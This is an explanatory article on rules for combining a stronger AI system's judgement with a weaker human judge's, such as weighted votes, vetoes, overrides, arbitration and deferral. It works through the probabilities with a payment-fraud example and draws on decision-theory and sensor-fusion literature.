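# Combining a strong system with a weaker judge: weights, vetoes and overrides

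## What are the ways to combine a strong system with a weaker judge?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided that the voters are equally competent, judge independently and are each right more often than not. His theorem does not cover two judges of unequal skill. When they disagree there is no majority, and there is good reason to trust one more than the other. This situation has become common because software now reads scans, scores defendants and screens transactions alongside people, sometimes more accurately than they do, while law and custom keep a person involved. Such cases need a rule for turning two answers into one decision.

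### One action, two judges

Suppose the proposed action is a payment that someone has asked a company to release. The payment is good if the request is genuine and bad if it is a fraud, and only good payments should go ahead. An AI system judges payments correctly 95% of the time and a human clerk 80% of the time, whether the payment is good or bad.

A judge's competence is the probability that the judge answers such a yes-or-no question correctly, which is 0.95 for the system and 0.80 for the clerk. Shapley and Grofman (1984) use the word this way in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, and suggest that a track record can reveal a judge's competence, as exam results do for students.

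A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge is better at recognizing bad cases or good ones, so doctors use two figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad (or diseased) cases that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of good (or healthy) cases that a judge passes. The system scores 95% on both and the clerk 80% on both. A different clerk who flagged 90% of bad payments but passed only 70% of good ones would also be right 80% of the time if half the payments were bad. If one payment in ten were bad, that clerk would be right only 72% of the time.

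The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, strongly affects how often a flag is correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 payments are bad. The system flags 95 of those and 45 of the 900 good ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is 95 out of 140, or 68%. The clerk flags 80 bad payments and 180 good ones, which gives 31%. With the same error rates but a base rate of 50%, their positive predictive values would be 95% and 80%.

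Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a more extreme case from the German public health institute. A rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% has a positive predictive value of 81.6% when one person in ten is infected, but only 2.0% when five in 10,000 are. Few people work this out unaided. When Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, between 65% and 93% answered incorrectly, depending on the problem.

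The two judges' errors are independent if, given the true answer, a mistake by one doesn't change the probability that the other is mistaken. The probabilities then multiply, so of every 100 bad payments, the system and the clerk both flag 76 (0.95 × 0.80), the system alone flags 19, the clerk alone flags 4, and both miss 1. The same split holds for good payments, with approvals in place of flags.

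Real judges may well make the same mistakes. If good forgeries fool both, the clerk might miss three of the five bad payments that the system misses and still be right 80% of the time overall. Three bad payments in 100 would then get past both judges, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. Independence is a convenient baseline, but anyone who wants to rely on a second judge has to check whether it holds.

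### The rules

The system and the judge agree in 77 of 100 cases, and every rule below keeps their shared answer. The rules differ only in how they handle the other 23 cases, and the system is right in 19 of those.

The simplest rule is to follow the stronger judge and ignore the weaker one. It lets through 5% of bad payments and blocks 5% of good ones.

A weighted vote gives each judge a weight based on competence, p. When errors are independent and the base rate is 50%, the weight that maximises accuracy is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). This is 2.94 for the system and 1.39 for the clerk, so the vote always follows the system and accuracy is again 95%.

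If the system and the judge have equal votes, a coin toss has to settle their disagreements. Out of 100 cases, the pair is right in the 76 where both are right and, on average, in half of the 23 where they disagree, which makes 87.5%. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that the accuracy of two such voters is always the simple average of their individual accuracies. A company that replaced its 95% accurate system with this arrangement would more than double its errors.

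A veto lets an action go ahead only if both judges approve. A bad payment then gets through only when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.20 = 1%). A good payment gets through only when both are right (76%), so the veto blocks 24% of good payments. The opposite rule, which releases a payment if either judge approves, lets through 24% of bad payments and blocks 1% of good ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares the same two rules for managers who screen investment projects, calling them hierarchy (both must approve) and polyarchy (one approval is enough). A polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy does, but also more bad ones.

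The names can mislead, because a veto is an "either" rule for flags, where one flag is enough to stop the payment. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives the corresponding formulas for diagnosis, which produce the same sensitivity, 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 99%, and the same specificity, 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

An override is a wider power. It lets one judge, usually the human, replace the other's decision in either direction, so the clerk can also release a payment that the system has blocked. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, write the resulting accuracy as a sum of three parts, which with the numbers of the example is 76 + 4a + 19b. Here a is the share of the system's wrong answers that the clerk rejects, and b is the share of its right answers that the clerk accepts, counting only cases in which the clerk's own first answer was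 different. A clerk who never gives way scores 80%, one who always gives way scores 95%, and one who could always tell good advice from bad would reach 99%. To beat the system, even a clerk who rejects every wrong answer must accept more than 15 of the 19 right ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove more generally that if the machine is the better judge and shared answers stand, the pair beats the machine exactly when the human is right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the human's answer prevails.

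European law includes both an override and a veto. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. For certain systems that identify people, nobody may act on an identification, with some exceptions, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If payments needed the same confirmation from two clerks who are each right 80% of the time, 0.2% of bad payments would get through and 39% of good ones would be blocked. The legal duties start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

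Arbitration sends disagreements to a further reviewer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a human and a machine decide separately, and a second human decides if they disagree. If the second human is also right 80% of the time, the example gives 76 + 0.80 × 23 = 94.4%, slightly less than the system alone, and requires a second human opinion on 23% of payments. To improve on the system, the second human would have to be right in more than 19 of every 23 conflicts, or 83%. The calculation also assumes that the two humans' errors are independent of each other as well as of the machine's, which is often false. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the second human sided with the AI in 71% of the conflicts in which it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. With independent errors the two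 figures would be about the same, so the cases that the AI gets wrong seem to be hard for people too.

The remaining option is to let the system decide most cases and send only some to the human, whose answer is then final. Computer scientists call this deferral, and Campagner and colleagues distinguish it from true combination because only one judge produces each final answer. Whether it improves accuracy depends on which cases go to the human. If the clerk takes over a random tenth of the payments, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5%. But suppose the system can pick out a tenth that contains three of the five errors it makes per hundred payments. The system would get only 70% of those payments right, so if the clerk still gets 80% right, the errors fall from five to four per hundred. The clerk may well do worse than 80% on them, though, for the reason just given about hard cases.

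| Rule | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked | Accuracy when half of all actions are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the system | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Follow the human | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Weighted vote (log-odds weights) | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Equal vote, coin toss on ties | 12.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Veto (both must approve) | 1% | 24% | 87.5% |
| Action if either approves | 24% | 1% | 87.5% |
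| Override by the human | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% | 76% to 99% |
| Arbitration by a second 80% human | 5.6% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Human decides a random tenth | 6.5% | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Human decides a well-chosen tenth | 4% | 4% | 96% |

The accuracy column depends on the even mix of good and bad payments. When one payment in ten is bad, the system is still right 95% of the time, but the veto's accuracy drops to 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 76 = 78.3%. Releasing a payment on a single approval raises accuracy to 0.1 × 76 + 0.9 × 99 = 96.7%, which is better than the system alone. In a batch of 1,000, the system flags and the clerk approves 19 bad payments and 36 good ones, so releasing these payments is right more often than blocking them. A weaker judge can therefore improve accuracy when the base rate is far from one half, but only under a rule that suits that base rate.

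### Three questions that people often confuse

Someone who knows the accuracy of the system and the judge, the base rate, and the relationship between their errors can in principle calculate the best rule without observing them at work. Without that knowledge, no compromise is safe in every situation. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied judges who report well-calibrated probabilities (of the cases to which they give 70%, 70% come true). They proved that any fixed way of combining the reports, unless it essentially always defers to the same judge, will in some situations do worse than the least accurate judge.

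An override can reach 99% accuracy in the example in theory, but its actual accuracy depends on how people use it, which has to be observed. When people in the datasets of *Beyond AI advice* disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and resisted it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Put into the formula above, those rates give about 86%, well below what the clerk would achieve by always giving way. This estimate is rough, since the AI in those datasets was right only 77% of the time and people might defer more readily to a better one. Still, a poor result like this counts against leaving the choice to the clerk's discretion, though a different rule might use the clerk's answers well.

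Which errors matter most depends on values, but accuracy counts every error the same. The equal vote, the veto and release on a single approval all score 87.5% in the table, yet a payments office would not treat them as interchangeable. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, the best rule depends on the decision maker's preferences as well as the judges' competence. Compared with the system alone, the veto stops 4 more of every 100 bad payments but also blocks 19 more of every 100 good ones. If good and bad payments are equally common, the veto is worth having only if letting a bad payment through costs more than 4.75 times as much as blocking a good one. A fraud that empties the account may easily cost that much more.

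## How much weight should a weaker judge get?

The weights of 2.94 and 1.39 in the payments example come from a theorem that covers panels of any size. Nitzan and Paroush published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but may differ in how well they judge what will achieve it. Lloyd Shapley had proved the theorem separately in 1979, and Shapley and Grofman later learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015) traces it to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on statistical tests.

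The rule gives each judge the log-odds weight, ln(p/(1−p)), adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. No other rule is right more often if the judges' competences are known and the following conditions hold, which Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules*, set out in full:

- There are two possible answers, and before anyone votes they are equally likely.
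- The judges' errors are independent.
- Each judge is equally competent whichever answer is correct.
- Both kinds of mistake cost the same.

### The proof

Suppose the system flags a payment as bad and three clerks, each right 80% of the time, approve it. If the payment is bad, the system is right and all three clerks are wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0076. If the payment is good, the system is wrong and all three clerks are right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0256. Good and bad payments are equally common, so the chance that this one is good is 0.0256 / 0.0332, or 77%, and the company should release it.

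Multiplying the probabilities requires the judges' errors to be independent. Dividing one product by the other simplifies the comparison. Each judge who voted "good" then contributes p/(1−p), the odds that the judge is right, and each judge who voted "bad" contributes the reciprocal, (1−p)/p. The system's odds are 19 to 1 and a clerk's are 4 to 1. The three clerks' odds multiply to 64, which is more than 19, so the panel should side with them. Two clerks' odds would multiply to only 16, so the panel should then side with the system.

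Taking logarithms turns these products into sums without changing which is larger. That gives 3 × 1.39 = 4.16 against 2.94 for three clerks, and 2.77 against 2.94 for two. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same number. (Shapley and Grofman label their logarithms as natural ones but print base-10 values, with no effect on their results.)

No other rule can do better than the weighted vote. A rule's accuracy is the sum, over every possible set of votes, of the probability that those votes occur and the rule's answer to them is correct. For each set of votes, a rule has to choose one of the two answers. The weighted vote always chooses the likelier one, which makes every term, and therefore the sum, as large as possible.

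The same argument shows how to adjust the totals when some of the conditions fail. If nine payments in ten are good, the base rate adds ln(9) = 2.20 to the side of release, like another judge with 90% competence who always votes to release. One clerk's approval then outweighs the system's flag by 3.58 to 2.94, which is why releasing a payment on a single approval did so well at that base rate. Unequal costs shift the balance in a similar way.

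A judge who is better at recognizing one kind of case needs a separate weight for each verdict. For example, a flag from the clerk who flags 90% of bad payments and 30% of good ones multiplies the odds that a payment is bad by 3. An approval multiplies the odds that it is good by 7, because the clerk approves 70% of good payments and only 10% of bad ones. Two such clerks should overrule the system when they both approve a payment it has flagged, because their combined factor of 49 exceeds the system's 19, but not when they both flag a payment it has approved, because their combined factor is then only 9.

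### Why the right weights never lower accuracy

Adding a judge of any quality cannot make a panel less accurate, as long as the panel uses the right weights. The panel can ignore the new judge, so its best rule is at least as accurate as the best rule without that judge.

This holds even for judges who are worse than a coin toss. A judge with 50% competence gets a weight of zero. One with 40% competence gets −0.41, so the panel should treat that judge's vote as mild evidence for the opposite answer. In practice, people who learned that their weight was negative might start voting the other way, as Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) point out in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, objects that the weights grow without limit as competence approaches 100%, and prefers weights with a floor and a ceiling for real elections.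 A company combining software with clerks has less reason to worry about negative weights, since it can drop a judge who does no better than chance.

### When to follow the best judge alone

If the best judge's weight is larger than all the other weights together, no combination of opposing votes can change the result, so the best rule is to follow that judge. The system decides alone as long as the other judges' odds multiply to less than the system's 19. Two clerks who are each right 80% of the time can't overrule it, because their odds multiply to 16. Each would need to be right more than 81.3% of the time. If the other judges are right only 60% of the time, with odds of 1.5 to 1, eight of them must all agree to overrule the system.

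The table shows what happens as clerks who are right 80% of the time join the system.

| Clerks added | Best rule | Accuracy under the best rule | Accuracy with equal votes (coin toss on ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow the system | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | Follow the system | 95% | 87.5% |
| 2 | Follow the system | 95% | 94.4% |
| 3 | Overrule the system if all three disagree with it | 96.8% | 93.2% |
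| 4 | Overrule the system if all four disagree with it | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| 5 | Overrule the system if at least four disagree with it | 98.0% | 96.1% |

If all votes count equally, the panel needs four clerks to make fewer errors than the system alone. With the right weights, the panel never does worse than the system. Three clerks reduce the errors from 50 to 32 per 1,000 payments, but they have to make 3,000 judgements to do it. A fourth clerk adds almost nothing, because the system and one clerk together still outweigh the other three (76 against 64).

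Weak judges can be more useful when there are several strong ones. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five judges who are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong judge alone. The best weights raise this to 92.7%. With those weights, the two strong judges decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't.

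The best rule can also change abruptly, even though the weights change smoothly. In a group with competences of 55%, 60% and 70%, the 70% judge should decide alone. If the 55% judge improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, with an accuracy of 71.9%. Each weight depends only on that judge's own competence, so only the improving judge's weight grows. The rule changes when that weight and the 60% judge's together exceed the 70% judge's.

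How often it is best to follow one judge depends on how competence varies. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares following the single best expert with taking a simple majority vote, under some assumptions about how skill is distributed among panel members. Following the expert is optimal far more often than the majority vote, especially in large panels. This result covers only how often each rule is optimal, and a large panel allows many weighted rules between the two, one of which may be better than both.

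### What happens when the weights are wrong

Small errors in the weights often make no difference, because different weights can produce identical decisions. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, weights of 0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 always give the same decision as weights of 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. Berend and colleagues note that a panel of five has only seven distinct weighted rules, ranging from following the best judge to a simple majority. They also prove that if all the judges but the best have equal votes, accuracy rises steadily as the best judge's weight approaches its ideal value and falls steadily beyond it. Under such a rule, a nearly right weight therefore gives nearly the best accuracy.

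Even when an error in the weights changes some decisions, accuracy can fall very little. Abramowitz and Mattei describe five experts with competences of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Letting the last expert decide alone is most accurate, at 90%, while equal votes would give 82%. In their example, the weights then come from an assessor who doesn't know the right answers and rates each expert by how often the two of them agree. If the assessor is right only 60% of the time, all the experts look mediocre, and the other four together can outvote the best one. Accuracy still falls only to 89.8%, because the new weights change the outcome only when all four oppose the best expert, and then the two sides are almost equally likely to be right.

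Errors in the weights are harmful when they change the outcome in cases that are not close. Suppose a company believes that two new judges are 85% accurate when they are 60% accurate. It gives each a weight of 1.73, so when both disagree with the system they outvote it by 3.47 to 2.94. At their true accuracy, their agreement justifies odds of only 2.25 to 1, against 19 to 1 for the system. The panel is right if the system is right and the two judges aren't both wrong (0.95 × 0.84 = 79.8%), or if the system is wrong and they are both right (0.05 × 0.36 = 1.8%). Its accuracy is 81.6%, compared with 95% for the system alone, so adding the judges more than triples the error rate.

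Underrating the judges does much less harm. If the two judges are 85% accurate and the company takes them for 60%, it follows the system and gets 95% accuracy instead of the 96.5% that a majority vote would have given. That is a loss of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for overrating the judges by the same amount. A company that is unsure how good its weaker judges are therefore has a strong reason to give them less weight.

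### Estimating weights from a track record

In practice a company has to estimate a judge's competence from test cases whose answers it knows, and a short test can be very misleading. A judge who is 60% accurate gets at least four out of five cases right about a third of the time, but gets at least 17 out of 20 right only 1.6% of the time.

Berend and Kontorovich studied how to set weights from such results. They point out that no rule based on test results is best for every possible set of true competences, and they analyse two simple methods. The first puts the observed success rate into the log-odds formula as if it were exact. This works well with plenty of data, but a judge who gets every test case right receives an infinite weight. The second uses the observed success rate minus one half as the weight. This never produces extreme values, but it undervalues excellent judges. It would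 give the system 0.45 and each clerk 0.30, so two clerks could outvote the system and accuracy would fall to 94.4%. In the worst case they found, a perfect judge sits with two others who are each right slightly more than 75% of the time. Those two can outvote the perfect judge, and they are both wrong in about one case in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that the method's choice of weights never loses more accuracy than that, about 6 percentage points.

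A third method assumes, before any testing, how common each level of competence is. Berend and Kontorovich prove that one formula is optimal given that assumption. If every level is equally likely, a judge who got k of m test cases right should have the weight ln((k+1)/(m−k+1)). A system that got 20 out of 20 right then receives a weight of 3.04 instead of infinity, and one that got 19 out of 20 right receives 2.30 instead of 2.94. Two clerks who each got 80 out of 100 right receive 1.35 each, or 2.70 together. When they agree, they should overrule the system that got 19 out of 20 right, even though its observed accuracy is much higher, because its record is too short to justify more trust. Testing the system on more cases could therefore improve the panel's decisions even if neither the system nor the clerks change.

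In the paper's simulations with five judges, this formula did best when data were scarce. In one simulation, where the judges' competences were fixed and one judge was almost perfect, treating the success rate as exact became the best of the three methods after about 13 test cases per judge. In the other, where competences were drawn at random from the whole range, the optimal formula did best at every sample size, and treating the success rate as exact beat subtracting one half only after about 60 test cases.

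The weight of a very accurate judge is the hardest to measure, because it depends on counting rare mistakes. For the system and three clerks, Berend and Kontorovich's bound guarantees with 95% probability that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value, given about 10,300 test cases for the system and 2,600 for each clerk. These numbers cover the worst case. By the usual normal approximation, about 400 cases would be enough for the system, but it would make only about 20 mistakes on them.

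Weights can sometimes be estimated without knowing any of the correct answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, inferred the reliability of nine small language models from the pattern of agreement among them. A model that often agrees with other reliable models counts as reliable, and the calculation repeats until the estimates settle. On 1,560 questions the weighted panel was right 76.9% of the time, 2.0 points more than the best single model and about as often as a panel with weights fitted to known answers. With equal weights, the panel would have scored 5.5 points lower, worse than the best model alone. The gain from weighting depends on how much the judges differ. For judges only slightly better than chance, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that the improvement in a standard bound on error is proportional to the variance of their accuracies.

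This approach can't work for one system and one clerk, because if they agree 77% of the time, the system could be 95% accurate and the clerk 80%, or the other way round. Even with more judges, it relies on agreement being a sign of accuracy. Rozza and colleagues state that their model assumes independent errors, but judges who share a blind spot also agree with each other, so they would look more reliable than they are.

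### Judges who make related errors

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive condition of the theorem, since anyone can estimate the base rate from data and adjust for it. Without independence, adding a judge still can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because the panel can ignore that judge. But the log-odds formula may no longer give the best rule, and a panel that uses it anyway can do worse than its best member.

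Suppose the three clerks learned the job from the same person, so they sometimes all give the same answer. In those cases their three votes carry the information of one but always outvote the system, so the panel is right only 80% of the time. In all other cases their errors are independent and the panel is right 96.8% of the time. If the shared answers make up more than about 11% of cases, the panel does worse than the system alone. If the clerks always answered alike, the panel would be right only 80% of the time, even though the weights would be exactly right for three independent clerks.

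Related errors don't always make a group less accurate. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has deceived that voter. Nobody knows which one. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, every voter has a competence of 60%, since each has a one-in-three chance of being the deceived one. A majority vote is right whenever the other two are both right, which is 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters of the same competence. If all three agree, they must be wrong. The best rule here, which no set of weights can express, is to follow a two-to-one majority but do the opposite of a unanimous vote. This raises accuracy to 82%.

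This is an artificial case, but the general condition behind it is useful. For groups in which all the members are alike, including in how their errors are related, Shapley and Grofman prove that weighted voting is best only if every majority is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Clerks who copy a common source would usually meet this condition, but a large majority among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

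Shapley and Grofman's remedy is to group judges whose errors are related into blocs. They find the best way to combine the votes within each bloc, measure how often the result is correct, and give the bloc the log-odds weight for that accuracy, as if it were a single judge. Three clerks who always agree would form one bloc with a competence of 80% and a weight of 1.39, so the system would decide alone. Shapley and Grofman expect the method to come very close to the best rule even with small correlations between blocs. In one of their examples, nine voters are split into three districts, each with three voters of the kind just described, who have a competence of 60% each. A simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority within each district and then a majority of the districts raises this to 90.5%.

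To form the blocs, a company needs to know which judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. It can't learn this from separate accuracy scores, so it has to give all the judges the same test cases. Ideally these include enough of the system's mistakes for the company to see whether the clerks would have caught them.

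## When does a lone weaker judge add anything?

A single weaker clerk adds nothing to the system if both only vote yes or no, their errors are independent, and each is as accurate on good payments as on bad ones. This follows from the log-odds weights, but a direct proof is short and shows more clearly what would have to change for the clerk to be useful.

### Why the second vote is redundant

Suppose the system is right with probability p and the clerk with probability q, where p > q > 1/2. Suppose also that good and bad payments are equally common and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The two votes can combine in four ways, and a rule has to give one answer for each.

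The judges agree in two of the patterns. They are both right with probability pq and both wrong with probability (1−p)(1−q), which is smaller, so the best answer is the shared one. In the other two patterns they disagree, and only the system is right with probability p(1−q), while only the clerk is right with probability q(1−p). The first probability is larger by p − q, so the best answer is the system's. The best rule therefore gives the system's answer in all four patterns, and its accuracy is p.

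A company that must settle every disagreement by the votes alone should side with the system, however small its lead over the clerk. When a clerk who is right 94% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 95% of the time, the clerk is right in only 45% of their disagreements.

The proof does not need the two judges' errors to be independent, though the errors do have to be related in the same way for good and bad payments. Each judge's accuracy is the share of cases in which both are right plus the share in which only that judge is right. The first share is the same for both, so the system is right alone more often than the clerk is, by p − q, however their errors are related. For example, a clerk could catch every one of the system's mistakes and still be right only 80% of the time. In 100 payments, this clerk is right alone in 5 and wrong alone in 20. The company should follow the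 system in all 25, because it can't tell from the votes in which 5 the clerk is right.

Whether the clerk's vote can change the decision depends on the base rate of bad payments. The system's flag multiplies the odds that a payment is bad by 19, and the clerk's approval divides them by 4, so the approval can overturn the flag only if good payments are more than 4.75 times as common as bad ones. Likewise, the clerk's flag can overturn the system's approval only if bad payments are more than 4.75 times as common as good ones. The clerk's vote is therefore redundant when between 17% and 83% of payments are bad. Within that range, the clerk can help only by supplying something that a vote with a single accuracy figure leaves out.

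### How sure each judge is

A vote doesn't show how confident the judge is. A clerk who is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent flags it, and so does one who is slightly suspicious. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey of ways to combine reports from sensors, points out that the standard rule for combining votes is optimal only given the information that the votes retain.

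Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much confidence is worth. It represents each judge's impression of a payment as a number, x. For bad payments, x follows a bell curve with an average of +d′/2, and for good payments, one with an average of −d′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, d′, is the judge's discrimination: how well the judge tells bad payments from good ones, regardless of how readily the judge flags payments. A judge who flags every payment with x above zero is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. That gives 84.1% for a d′ of 2 and 69.1% for a d′ of 1.

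The best way to pool two such impressions takes four steps to work out:

1. An impression of x multiplies the odds that the payment is bad by the height of the "bad" curve at x divided by the height of the "good" curve. The logarithm of this ratio is (x + d′/2)²/2 − (x − d′/2)²/2, which simplifies to d′x.
2. If the impressions are independent for each kind of payment, the logarithms add. The best rule blocks the payment when d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂ is above zero.
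3. The average of this total is (d′₁² + d′₂²)/2 for bad payments and minus that for good ones, so the averages are d′₁² + d′₂² apart. The standard deviation of the total is √(d′₁² + d′₂²).
4. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the discrimination of the pair, √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

Judges with a d′ of 2 and 1 therefore have a pooled d′ of √5, or 2.24, and an accuracy of 86.8%. The weaker judge, who is right 69.1% of the time, adds 2.7 percentage points to the stronger judge's accuracy. The improvement comes from disagreements in which the stronger judge is nearly undecided. If the stronger judge's impression is −0.2 and the weaker judge's is +1, the weighted total is 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 1 = 0.6, and the odds that the payment is bad are about 1.8 to 1. If the judges had only voted, the stronger judge's vote to approve would have decided the outcome.

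In the payments example, accuracies of 95% and 80% correspond to d′ values of 3.29 and 1.68. The result then depends on who reports a degree of confidence.

| What the judges report | Accuracy of the best rule |
|---|---|
| Both only vote | 95.0% |
| The clerk gives a degree of confidence, the system votes | 95.5% |
| The system gives a degree of confidence, the clerk votes | 96.2% |
| Both give a degree of confidence | 96.8% |

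When the system and the clerk both report exactly how confident they are, one clerk removes about as many errors as three clerks who only vote. The system's confidence alone provides most of that gain, because it identifies the payments where even a mediocre second opinion can change the decision. This is convenient for a company, since software often computes a score before it gives a verdict.

These figures assume that the company knows what each judge's confidence means. A clerk who claims to be certain about everything would overrule the system far too often if the company took those claims literally. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a statistical model that allows for differences in how people and algorithms express confidence when they classify images.

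Correlation between the two judges' impressions can eliminate the gain from combining them. If the correlation is r within each kind of payment, the square of the pooled d′ is (d′₁² − 2r·d′₁d′₂ + d′₂²)/(1 − r²). For judges with d′ of 2 and 1, the pair's accuracy is 86.8% with no correlation, 84.9% at a correlation of 0.25, and 84.1% at 0.5, the same as the stronger judge alone. A correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 93.7%. The weaker judge adds nothing when the correlation equals the weaker d′ divided by the stronger, which is 0.51 for the system and the clerk.

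Beyond that point, the weaker judge becomes useful again. At a correlation of 0.8 the pair is back at 86.8%, but the best rule gives the weaker judge a negative weight. The two judges then share most of their errors, so subtracting some of the weaker judge's impression from the stronger judge's cancels part of the shared error. A company would need a very good estimate of the correlation before relying on this.

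### A rare but reliable flag

Even plain votes can be useful if the weaker judge is much better at one kind of case than the other. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) gives the best rule for combining fixed yes-or-no reports from independent sensors. In the form given in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), each sensor that flags a case adds ln((1 − m)/f) to a total, where m is the share of bad cases it misses and f is the share of good cases it flags. Each sensor that doesn't flag the case adds ln(m/(1 − f)), which is normally negative. The rule flags the case if the total exceeds a threshold, which is zero if good and bad cases are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When m equals f, the rule reduces to the log-odds weights.

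An investigator in the clerk's place might flag only 30% of bad payments but just 0.5% of good ones, for an overall accuracy of about 65%. A flag from this investigator multiplies the odds that a payment is bad by 0.30/0.005 = 60. An approval multiplies them by 0.70/0.995 = 0.70, so it carries little information.

| System | Investigator | Odds that the payment is bad | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
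| Flags | Flags | 1,140 to 1 | Block |
| Flags | Approves | 13.4 to 1 | Block |
| Approves | Flags | 3.2 to 1 | Block |
| Approves | Approves | 1 to 27 | Release |

The best rule is to block any payment that either the system or the investigator flags. In 10,000 payments, half of them bad, the system lets 250 bad ones through, and the investigator catches 75 of those. The investigator also stops about 24 good payments that the system would have released. Total errors fall from 500 to 449, which raises accuracy from 95% to 95.5%.

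A clerk who is right 94% of the time about both kinds of payment is far more accurate than the investigator but adds nothing, because the clerk's flag multiplies the odds by only 15.7, which is not enough to overcome the factor of 19 from the system's approval. An investigator who is right 65% of the time about both kinds would add nothing either, with a factor of 1.9. A lone weaker judge helps only if its flag is more reliable than the system's approval, and the size of the gain then depends on how often the flag occurs.

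The flag has to be more reliable when bad payments are rare. If one payment in ten is bad, the investigator's 60 is no longer enough, because the flag would need more than 171, which is the system's 19 multiplied by 9 for the base rate. In 10,000 payments, the investigator would stop 15 more bad ones and 43 more good ones. The decisions would be less accurate overall, but the vetoes could still be worthwhile if letting a bad payment through cost about three times as much as blocking a good one.

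The investigator's flags also lose their value if they mostly point to crude frauds that the system catches anyway. To make up for the 24 good payments that the flags stop, the investigator has to catch at least 24 of the 250 bad payments that the system misses, or 9.5%. If the investigator's errors are independent of the system's, the investigator catches 30% of them, but a real investigator may well do worse on frauds that fool the system. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated votes, but the extended rule requires knowing how strongly the votes are correlated within each kind of case.

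A company can avoid estimating these quantities separately by keeping a record of the payments that the system approved and the investigator flagged. If blocking a good payment is as bad as approving a bad one, blocking these payments improves accuracy when more than half of them turn out to be bad. Such payments are rare, so the record takes time to build. Testing the investigator on good payments alone is slow too. An investigator who flags 30% of bad payments and 1.6% of good ones would only break even, yet would have about a 17% chance of raising at most one false flag in a test of 200 good payments.

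### When can a pair beat both of its members?

Researchers call it complementarity when the pair does better than either member alone. This is a stricter test than whether a machine helps a person. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes, if the machine is more accurate, people can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why they should be involved. Passing the test doesn't settle whether the arrangement is worthwhile. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the measure doesn't account for the size and cost of the gain. The investigator, for example, passes the test but has to review about 98 of the payments that the system approves for every error avoided.

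A person's advantage over a machine often comes from private information, such as a phone call from a customer whose account has just been hacked. The psychologist Paul Meehl called situations where a person can see that an algorithm is wrong "broken leg" cases. Campagner and colleagues formalize this as a requirement that the human is sometimes right when the algorithm is wrong. An ordinary clerk with independent errors meets that requirement in 4 of every 100 payments and is still redundant. The person, or the rule that combines the two answers, must also be able to recognize when the human is right and the algorithm is wrong.

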